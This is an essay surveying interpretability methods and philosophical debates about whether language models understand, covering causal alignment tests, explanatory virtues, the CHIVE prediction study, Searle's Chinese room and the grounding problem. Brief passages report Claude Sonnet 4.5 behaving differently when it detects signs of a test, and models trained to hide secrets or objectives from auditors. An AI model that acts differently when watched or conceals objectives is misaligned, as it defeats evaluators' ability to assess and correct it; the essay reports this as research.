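Researchers can restrict which alignments they allow. Allowing only linear alignments excludes the XOR trick, and allowing only alignments with individual neurons is stricter still, which is one reason the neuron dispute matters. But neither restriction is enough. Méloux and colleagues' 45,543 explanations all assigned logical operations to individual neurons. Researchers using a linear alignment can also find S = x + y in a layer that only stores x and y, because x + y is a weighted sum of the two. If the network later adds its stored numbers, patching that sum from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives an output of 12 (9 + 3), even though the network hasn't added anything by that layer.

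Combining several tests, such as checking for dormant directions, rules out more candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify causally any parts it leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone can decide between explanations, because it would be odd to reject an entirely different one just for using one more neuron.

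A network may have several correct explanations, just as classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different quantities but make the same predictions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, avoid choosing one explanation by testing whether two networks work in the same way. Their method changes parts of each network that don't matter for the task, then compares the internal activations of the altered networks. They tried it on networks built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The similarity score averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting methods, but 0.01 between networks that sorted and networks that counted. The method could let researchers apply an explanation of a small model to a large one, although they would still have to explain the small model.

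Others ask only that an explanation let people predict and control a model. Wu and colleagues defended their method for finding directions partly on these grounds after Makelov and colleagues criticised it. Neurons do well by this standard. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering models' behaviour with neurons works about as well as using trained methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks towards work that should help with safety within about 18 months.

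That is a reasonable standard for an engineer who needs to stop a model from doing something harmful. But it isn't enough for someone who wants to know why a model rejected them, because a patch can turn a rejection into an approval through a pathway that played no part in the original decision. If an expert told Alex that patching a "race" direction had changed his result, he should ask whether the effect remained after removing the part of that direction that has no connection to the output.

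## When researchers can say they understand a network

Someone who can control a network may or may not understand it, depending on how understanding is defined. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one.

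### Prediction and control

Prediction alone is too weak a criterion, since even someone who wrongly believes that Claude adds by carrying the 1 can predict its sums. Sharkey and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that the prediction come from knowledge of the mechanisms. But requiring predictions for "arbitrary inputs" is too strict if taken literally. A programmer who knows exactly why a model misread one line of code seems to understand that mistake, even if they can't predict what the model would write about a poem.

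Control is even weaker evidence of understanding. A user can reliably change a language model's behaviour by typing "answer in French" without knowing anything about its mechanisms. Barez and colleagues describe a less trivial case, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when a prompt contained signs of a test. Researchers found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to suppress its awareness of being tested, which let them observe how it behaved without that awareness. They did not fully explain how the model recognises a test. Their success showed that the direction affects the model's behaviour, but not what computation the direction belongs to.

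### Knowing the whole mechanism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a stricter criterion in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's. Carrying the 1 gives the right sums but fails this test because it implies different activations.

A printout of the entire network passes this test perfectly, but almost nobody could learn anything from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers already know everything about a network at the level of its arithmetic. Researchers don't yet know the algorithm that the arithmetic carries out, so a good explanation also has to compress that detail. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also want compression in a theory of how networks learn,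 and compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world.

Detailed measurements of a system may not reveal the algorithm it runs. An early warning of this came from a 2016 neuroscience paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the field's standard methods to a microprocessor. Engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked, but the methods failed to explain it.

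Suppose that removing one transistor from a chip stops one program and leaves three others running. A researcher might conclude that the transistor exists for that program, when it actually helps to add numbers and only that program adds. The researcher has correctly identified a cause but still doesn't know how the chip adds. Interpretability researchers risk the same mistake when they switch off part of a network and note which tasks fail.

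Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations of networks on five dimensions, and think a strong method should do well on all of them.

| Dimension | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether a part's importance score matches the effect of changing that part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a reworded input |
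| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can use the explanation to predict the model or repair its errors |

For causal validity, they suggest three measures:

- necessity = 1 − (performance without the part / normal performance)
- sufficiency = performance with only that part / normal performance
- specificity = effect on this behaviour / total effect on all behaviours tested

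A genuine cause can score high on one of these measures and low on the other. If either of two parts can do a task alone, as in the OR model, removing one changes nothing, so each has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. If the task needs both parts, as in the AND model, each has a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that networks often have redundant pathways, which makes it hard for an explanation to score well on both measures.

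Measuring specificity would prevent some mistakes about the chip. A transistor that all four programs need equally scores 1/4, so nobody would assign it to one program. But the transistor that helps with addition scores a perfect 1 until someone tests another program that adds, because the score depends on which other behaviours the researcher thought to include.

The framework also does not set a pass mark for its scores, and Barez and colleagues concede that any pass mark may lack a theoretical basis.

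### Choosing between explanations by their virtues

Competing explanations that pass the same tests have also been found outside exhaustive searches of tiny networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) reports that two teams studying the same algorithmic task produced apparently valid explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between such rivals by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They define most of them mathematically:

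- **Accuracy:** the probability that the explanation gives to the observations researchers used to construct it.
- **Fruitfulness:** the probability it gives to new observations.
- **Simplicity:** how few things it assumes, how short its description is, or how short a program could generate it.
- **Falsifiability:** whether it makes predictions that could turn out wrong.
- **Unification:** how much better it accounts for observations together than one at a time.

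Unification is the least obvious of these. Suppose researchers explain a network's success with French and Spanish plurals by a single part that handles both and has a 1/2 chance of working. Under this explanation, each success has a probability of 1/2, and so do both together. If the successes were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The gain from unification is therefore log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4), or 1 bit.

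Good explanations should also be "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation as

log(accuracy) − complexity

and call it hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. Suppose an explanation takes 30 bits to state and the logarithm of its accuracy is −20, for a score of −50. Adding an exception for one awkward case costs 8 bits. If the exception improves the fit by only 3 bits, the score falls to −55, so the exception is an excuse. If it improves the fit by 12 bits, the score rises to −46, and the original explanation was missing something.

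Two different explanations can both be hard to vary, because the test considers only small edits to each. A false explanation can also pass. The explanation that Claude adds by carrying the 1 is short, testable and covers every sum, and no small edit would improve it if the observations are only Claude's answers. It fails only when the observations include the network's activations. Claude's actual method is arguably more complicated. The virtues are therefore most useful for choosing among explanations that already fit the evidence from inside the network.

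Current methods have weaknesses by these standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, without principles that connect the circuits. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders can keep adding features with little justification, which makes those explanations easy to vary.

They find compact proofs more promising. In this approach, researchers turn an explanation of a model into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain level. Running the model on every possible input also proves its accuracy, but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation should give nearly as strong a guarantee with far less. The test is attractive because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to do well on it, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for large models.

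None of this ensures that a person can follow the explanation. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. It used a Fourier transform, a technique that represents numbers with waves, and researchers recognised this only in retrospect. That explanation is true, and a mathematician may find it illuminating, but most people can't follow it. An explanation can also be easy to follow but false, like carrying the 1, which a child can grasp.

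### Whether interpretability tools help to predict a model

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested several current tools on prediction. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's replies, mostly to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 up to max − 1 and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrote that it returns 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. Other edits narrowed down the cause:

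| Version of the prompt | Replies with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Comment added saying what each parameter does | 73% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |

By Woodward's test, the names were a cause of the mistake, and the rest of the script apparently was not. These experiments support predictions about untried prompts, but they don't show the steps inside Gemma that led from the names to the wrong range.

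The investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, also wrote an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues took only the measured results as the truth. They turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less, and left out the claims in between. This gap is sensible because, with 30 replies to each version, the difference between two rates can have a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims were hard to dismiss, since the investigator had thought each of those edits worth testing.

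Another AI agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each of 1,294 claims about Gemma was true. In the baseline condition, it saw only the claim and the transcript of the conversation. In the others, it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- **An activation oracle**, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- **A natural-language autoencoder**, which writes a description of an activation pattern.
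- **A sparse autoencoder**, which lists the most active features, each with a short description.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors. The scores are on the same scale as the pneumonia models' scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
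| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more consultations made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

This may be because the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom the link between them. An AI judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6 per cent). Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of the true claims, but also for 30 per cent of the false ones, and they barely improved the predictor's performance over using the transcript alone.

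Such clues can also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Before consulting the autoencoder, the predictor leaned towards the right answer, that the default setting mattered. It changed its mind because the autoencoder's descriptions kept referring to famous streamers, and xqc is one. When the investigator changed the default, Gemma stopped looking up xqc, which showed that the setting did matter.

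Like probes, the tools read activations without changing them. Karvonen and colleagues gave the predictors read-only access because a predictor that could edit the prompt or patch the network could run the experiment instead of predicting its result. The study is therefore not evidence against patching or methods that trace a network's parameters. The predictors were also AI agents, so the study doesn't show how much the tools would help a person.

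Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an unusual objective and asked an auditor to find it. Karvonen and colleagues argue convincingly that the tools helped in those tests because a secret word stands out when it is active inside the network but appears nowhere in the prompt. The causes of ordinary mistakes are usually in the prompt already, so they don't stand out.

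Some researchers defend these tools as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. Two older Claude models, given only a description of each behaviour, named the same cause within three guesses at least 60 per cent of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that finding out which hypothesis is right is often harder than coming up with one.

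### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, each with a yes-or-no answer. Both models became much better at judging new claims, including claims about simulated conversations unlike those in the training data. On these tests, they came within 0.03 of the score that Claude Opus 4.8 got by reading the transcript.

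The training also helped with planted hints, which it had not covered. In one test, users asked whether someone had behaved badly and added their own opinion, and the researchers asked the model whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it had not. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, in only 11 per cent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

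These models may not have learned to observe their own workings. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen3-8B as well as Qwen3-8B predicted itself, and the same held with the roles reversed. A model can evidently predict itself well from the kind of evidence an outsider could use. Mayne and colleagues did find a small advantage for self-explanations, so whether models also observe their own workings remains an open question.

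When models were trained to explain their behaviour in full, the explanations helped weaker AI predictors. But they made stronger predictors less accurate, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A person who can't check such an explanation could easily be misled in the same way.

### Complete or useful understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Barez and colleagues call two of the positions pragmatic and ambitious. Neel Nanda and other pragmatists argue that researchers can do a lot of good without fully understanding a network. They prefer to work on tasks that resemble future safety problems, such as finding a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, and to use whatever method works, even if it doesn't involve examining the network's internals. Leo Gao and others with the ambitious view want to reverse-engineer networks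 into a transparent theory that predicts the networks' behavior. They argue that researchers with only partial knowledge of a network can't rule out hidden failures or deception.

The disagreement is largely about whether researchers need to show that something is absent. A few experiments were enough to show that parameter names caused Gemma's mistake. But to show that nothing in a model would ever lead it to deceive its users, researchers would have to know what its unexamined parts do. The ambitious camp seems right that partial knowledge isn't enough to show this. The pragmatists can reply that nobody can show it yet, and Gao agrees that current tools fall far short. In the meantime, developers have to use the evidence they have to decide which models to release.

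It is also unclear what would count as complete understanding. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) rejects the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems without treating one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This seems right for choosing a level, but an explanation based on a useful division can still misidentify what caused a particular output.

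### Whether an expert's understanding reaches users

Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation that is clear to interpretability researchers may be unclear to experts in other fields, and vice versa. For example, a pathologist and an interpretability researcher could each correctly explain the same tissue classifier without being able to follow the other's explanation.

How much a user learns from an expert's true explanation depends on how general it is. Suppose an expert tells a programmer that the names "max" and "min" caused Gemma's mistake. This is true, but the programmer might then rename the parameters "upper" and "lower", and Gemma would still get the range wrong more than half the time. If the expert had said that names that suggest a range cause the mistake, the programmer would know to avoid "upper" and "lower" too.

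The programmer can also check this explanation by renaming the parameters and asking Gemma again a few times. If the expert had said that a direction in Gemma's activations caused the mistake, the programmer would have to trust the expert and would have little idea what to do differently. Explanations that refer to things users can see and change are therefore the easiest to pass on to them, even if an engineer needs explanations about activations.

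The same goes for explanations from automated researchers. CHIVE's investigations cost roughly one to two dollars each, so a company could in principle investigate many of its users' questions. Users could look at the results of the AI investigator's experiments, so they wouldn't have to decide whether it understands anything.

Interpretability research gives people an understanding of a network only if its results can be put in terms they grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a network may rely on "alien concepts" that no human could understand. Their weak principle of explanatory optimism holds that people can understand most of what matters for a network's behaviour, and their strong version holds that they can understand all of it. They argue for neither version and invite others to prove or refute them. If both are false, an automated researcher might predict and control a network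 using concepts it could never explain to anyone, and people would have to judge its claims by its track record.

Even a perfect account of a network may not explain the decision that a user receives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability research explains models, but people use systems in which a model is one component. For example, a bank might combine its model's score with a fixed rule against lending to anyone under 21. A 20-year-old applicant could then receive a full explanation of their score and still not know that the bank refused the loan because of their age.

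## Arguments over whether a language model can understand

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether to send home a pneumonia patient who has asthma, and the model advises admitting the patient. The doctor may think the model said this because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. People explain one another's advice by giving reasons like this, and here the doctor is assuming that the model understands something about asthma. But a good reason for the advice may not be its cause. Perhaps the doctor also wrote that the family was worried, and without that sentence the model would have advised sending the patient home.

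*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) distinguishes understanding *in* language models from people's understanding *with* them. It cites the philosopher Emily Sullivan's argument that how much people can understand with a model depends partly on how much the model itself understands. This connection is weaker for a single output, because a model can know a lot about a subject and still answer for some unrelated reason. For example, Gemma could explain most of a script correctly, but the names of two parameters made it misread one function. Even if models were proven to understand medicine, a doctor still wouldn't know what caused a particular piece of advice.

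### Four senses of "understand"

People who argue about whether models understand often mean different things by the word.

| Sense | What it would take to understand asthma |
|---|---|
| Linguistic meaning | Knowing what the word "asthma" refers to and what sentences about it mean |
| Grasp of a subject | Connecting facts about asthma and applying them to a new patient |
| Causal grasp | Knowing what would happen to the patient without treatment |
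| Conscious experience | Knowing what it feels like to be short of breath |

A doctor who has never had trouble breathing can understand asthma in every sense except knowing what it feels like. Someone can know what the word "inflation" means without understanding much economics. An argument that language models lack one kind of understanding therefore may not show that they lack the others.

### Searle's Chinese room

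In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which turn out to be excellent answers. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The person does everything that a computer running the same program would do.
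2. The person doesn't understand Chinese.
3. The computer has nothing relevant that the person lacks.
4. So running a program is not enough to make a computer understand Chinese.

The systems reply to Searle is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes, and the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person does not. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.

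Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, becoming the whole system, and would still not understand Chinese. But this assumes that people must be aware of any understanding produced by the rules they follow in their heads. Suppose a bank clerk memorises the rule "subtract twice the second number from the first" and never learns that the numbers are incomes and debts. The calculation could still be about debt, even though the clerk doesn't know it.

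Searle's argument still applies to a neural network, which multiplies numbers instead of matching shapes, because a person could do the multiplications by hand given enough time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that Searle's story makes it easy to forget how much memory and knowledge of the world the program would need. In his view, readers picture someone shuffling a few cards and conclude that nothing in the room could understand anything.

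Searle's argument seems strongest if understanding requires conscious experience. The systems reply would then imply a second conscious mind in the room, which is hard to believe without other evidence. Searle's argument is much weaker if understanding means grasping a subject or causes. The room can answer questions about what would happen to a patient without treatment, and the fact that the person inside doesn't know what the answers mean is no evidence that the system lacks that knowledge. However, this reply depends on good answers being evidence of understanding, and another thought experiment casts doubt on that.

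### Block's table

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses using an enormous table, in which its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and returns the next line. It would respond just as an intelligent person might, but only by looking up its replies.

A small version of the table is easy to build, with 10,000 entries that hold the sum of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Someone who tests it with questions such as "what if the first number were 37 instead of 36?" will get the right answer every time, although no part of the machine adds. An experiment on the machine's internals would reveal this. Changing the entry for 36 + 59 makes only that sum wrong, whereas damaging a step in a machine that really adds would usually make many sums wrong.

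One reply is that nobody could build the full table. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are

20,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰

possible sequences of 100 words. Even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, the table would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that behaviour doesn't guarantee understanding. But it does mean that any real machine that copes with a huge variety of new conversations must be doing something other than looking them up.

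According to Beckmann and Queloz, sceptics treat language models as real-world approximations of Block's machine. On this view, a model has learned a vast number of patterns, such as that "dog" often follows "The best pet is a", but has no grasp of the facts behind them. Beckmann and Queloz think that a single model combines shallow mechanisms like this with more sophisticated ones. If they are right, it makes more sense to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer than to ask whether the model understands.

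Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, agree that we can't tell what a model is capable of from its outputs alone. A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, or fail despite having it, as people do when they are distracted or run out of working memory.

They also reject the common argument that a language model can't understand because it only predicts the next word. Predicting the next word describes the model's task but not how the model performs it. To predict what follows "36 + 59 =", a model could look up the sum, guess it, or work out the last digit and the approximate size separately, as Claude did.

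### The octopus and the meaning of words

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published another well-known argument in 2020. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, retell it. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers both people itself, although it knows nothing about coconuts or trees. The argument has three premises:

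1. Meaning connects words to something other than words. For Bender and Koller, this is what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. The octopus has access only to the signals.
3. Signals alone can't reveal what they are connected to.

The octopus therefore learns the form of English but not its meaning, and the same is true of a model trained only on text.

Bender and Koller also predicted that the octopus would eventually give itself away, for instance when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version of the story the islanders may never notice the switch. The prediction now looks wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because the octopus could give perfect answers without knowing what any of them meant.

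One reply rejects the first premise by appealing to inferential-role theories, which hold that a word's meaning consists at least partly in its connections to other words. Someone who concludes from "Tom is a bachelor" that Tom is unmarried already knows much of what "bachelor" means. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) quotes researchers who think that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning in this way.

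Connections between words account well for the meanings of "bachelor", "and" and "larger", but less well for the meaning of "left". If "left" had always meant right and "right" had always meant left, a detailed description of a town would describe its mirror image, but every connection between the words would be the same. Those connections therefore can't determine which side "left" refers to. *Large Language Models Understanding* (Nissani, 2025) argues that an inherent ambiguity prevents current language models from understanding at all, but the example of "left" supports only the narrower conclusion that connections between words can't always determine what a word refers to. An engineer could know how the tank levels at a chemical plant affect one another without knowing which of the tanks outside the window is "tank 3".

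Another reply is that the third premise is false, because what people write reflects their dealings with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the order of words often follows the order of events, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered". Words for similar colours may also appear together more often than words for very different ones. A reader of billions of sentences could learn a lot about the world from such patterns.

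The traces don't determine what "left" refers to either, but the word's history might. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet when they talk about it, their words refer to it, because they learned the term from others in a chain that leads back to people who have handled it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in such a chain.

### Whether text can teach causes

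Mitchell and Krakauer think that humanlike understanding depends on concepts, by which they mean compact mental models that include knowledge of causes. Their example is the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's use of gravity to explain how the planets move. They contrast these concepts with the enormous sets of correlations that language models learn. In 2022, they thought even the best language models lacked this kind of understanding, apart from limited traces of it.

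Learning only correlations does not necessarily prevent a language model from grasping causes, because correlations between words are different from correlations between the things the words describe. The hospital records in the pneumonia project showed only that asthmatics died less often. A medical article about the project would add that asthmatics survived because they went straight to intensive care. A model trained on that article could pick up this causal claim, which was missing from the records, by learning which words tend to go together.

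People learn most of what they know about causes from testimony too. But the model may only be able to repeat the claim. To show that it understands the cause, it would have to apply the claim to cases the article doesn't mention, such as a hospital with no intensive care unit.

### The grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more unfamiliar symbols. He concluded that symbols need grounding, a connection to what they stand for that doesn't depend on an outside interpreter, and proposed to ground them in perception. A common argument about language models similarly holds that words need grounding, that grounding requires perception or action, and that a model trained only on text has neither.

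Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the requirement of perception or action. Connecting the word "dog" to a picture of a dog only connects one representation to another, and it still needs explaining why the picture is about dogs. To a computer, a picture is just another list of numbers. They use the term "referential grounding" for the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, and drawing on philosophical theories of representation, they set two conditions for it:

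- An internal state carries information about something in the world, perhaps indirectly.
- The system has that state because evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying this information.

Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it. In an analogy from Millière and Buckner, someone throws block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. The condition about selection allows a representation to be wrong, which a ripple can't be. For example, cells in the visual system have the function of detecting edges because evolution favoured cells that did so. If one of them fires when there is no edge, that is an error.

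Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models meet the first condition because people write text about the world. For the second condition, they mainly argue that developers train chatbots further by rewarding factually accurate answers, which favours internal states that track the facts. They argue more tentatively that learning to predict text could be enough in some limited domains, such as board games. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions.

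The argument from rewards is incomplete because raters reward answers they believe to be true. If most raters believe a myth, training favours states that track their opinion rather than the truth. This matters less when answers can be tested directly, such as by checking that a program runs correctly.

Harnad also objects to relying on other people's experience. Someone who has seen horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes". But Harnad thinks a learner has to ground some words directly first, or the descriptions only define words with other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that language models differ substantially from living things because they depend entirely on people's contact with the world. Cojocariu (2026) argues in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that the problem remains unsolved.

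Some newer models have more direct contact with the world. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language and robot movements. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully. An argument that depends on a model being trained only on text doesn't apply to these systems.

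A reader of the blog post objected that a thermometer doesn't understand temperature, even though its reading follows the temperature. That is true, but Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's words can refer to things, and say explicitly that this doesn't entail understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference is worth if it doesn't entail understanding. Showing that a model's words refer to things would answer the claim in the octopus argument that they are about nothing, but it wouldn't show that the model understands a subject.

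Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose randomly set parameters happen to match those of a trained model exactly. On their account, the trained model's words can refer to things, but the untrained model's can't, because nothing selected its internal states for any purpose. Yet both models would give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every prompt, and would respond identically to every change inside the network. A doctor who wants to know which part of a message caused a piece of advice could therefore run the same experiments on either model. Reference may help to explain how training produced the network, but it doesn't explain which change to the message would have changed the advice.

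### Whether understanding requires experience

Mitchell and Krakauer give an example in which having a body seems to matter. People know what a tickle is because they have felt one, while a language model can use the word but has never had the sensation. If understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a feeling, no amount of text will give a model that understanding.

This is convincing for tickles, but few subjects are like that. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, uses Block's distinction between conscious experience and the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they need only the availability of information, which current models can have. On this view, a model could understand tax law without feeling anything.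 Searle would disagree, but a client doesn't need to settle the matter to find out whether a model has applied a tax rule correctly.

### What researchers believe

Mitchell and Krakauer report that AI researchers used to agree that their systems didn't understand what they processed, but now disagree about large language models. In a 2022 survey of 480 language technology researchers, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49 per cent disagreed.

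*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), the survey's report, found that agreement rose to 67 per cent for models that also learn from images and other data. Only 36 per cent thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. In the United States, 61 per cent of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand, compared with only 31 per cent in Europe. The organisers deliberately didn't define "understand", so an even split doesn't show that researchers were evenly divided on any one sense of the word.

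Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. The researchers ticked the abilities that they thought current systems lacked:

| Ability | Share who ticked it as lacking |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | 36% |
| Embodiment (being situated in a physical environment) | 53% |
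| Reasoning | 59% |
| Consciousness | 63% |

Højer and colleagues see the 36 per cent as a change since the even split of 2022. The comparison is weak, because the earlier survey was about what a model could do in principle and the later one was about what existing systems lacked. Respondents could also leave a box unticked without believing that models had the ability. Forty-seven per cent didn't tick embodiment, although ChatGPT has no body. The differences within the later survey are more informative. Many more researchers denied that models could reason than denied that they understood language, which suggests that they separated linguistic meaning from other kinds of understanding. Their answers are about models much weaker than today's.

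Position papers and interviews from 2026 still disagree, though some now specify which sense of "understanding" they mean. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains, such as multi-step reasoning, but not humanlike understanding based on experience. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell explains why AI doesn't think or reason as humans do. These views are compatible, since a system could be good at reasoning without doing it in a human way. In *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026), a Russian news report, Antipov describes five scientists who couldn't agree on what counts as intelligence.

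Becoming familiar with language models doesn't necessarily make people more willing to agree that the models understand. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study in which Yibo Meng and colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As the scholars came to recognise that AI-written philosophy was formally competent, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned to tell fluent writing from real thought, or they may have raised the standard each time a model met it. To tell which, researchers would have to ask them in advance what would change their minds.

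## What behaviour and internal evidence show about understanding in language models

Only experiments on actual models, not arguments about Chinese rooms and octopuses, can show which mechanism produced a particular answer. Beckmann and Queloz have collected many such experiments. Like many philosophers, they think understanding is a grasp of how things are connected, and they distinguish three kinds by what a model connects.

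| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Facts about how things currently stand | The board in a game of Othello |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Addition on a clock face |

All three concern how a model organises information, so none of them bears on whether it is conscious.

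### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

People refer to the Golden Gate Bridge in many ways, such as "San Francisco's most famous landmark", and in hundreds of languages. A model predicts text better if it treats all of these as references to the same thing. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. They also checked that the feature was most active only when the input mentioned or showed the bridge, because it might otherwise have been a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

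Neither check shows that the model uses the feature. Any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever the text is about. Similarly, a researcher could probably find jet streams in the numbers of a climate simulation that has no variable for them, but few people would say the simulation understands jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz therefore adopt a stricter criterion from other philosophers, under which a feature represents the bridge only if it helps cause what the model writes about the bridge and the model's use of it explains why the model gets things right.

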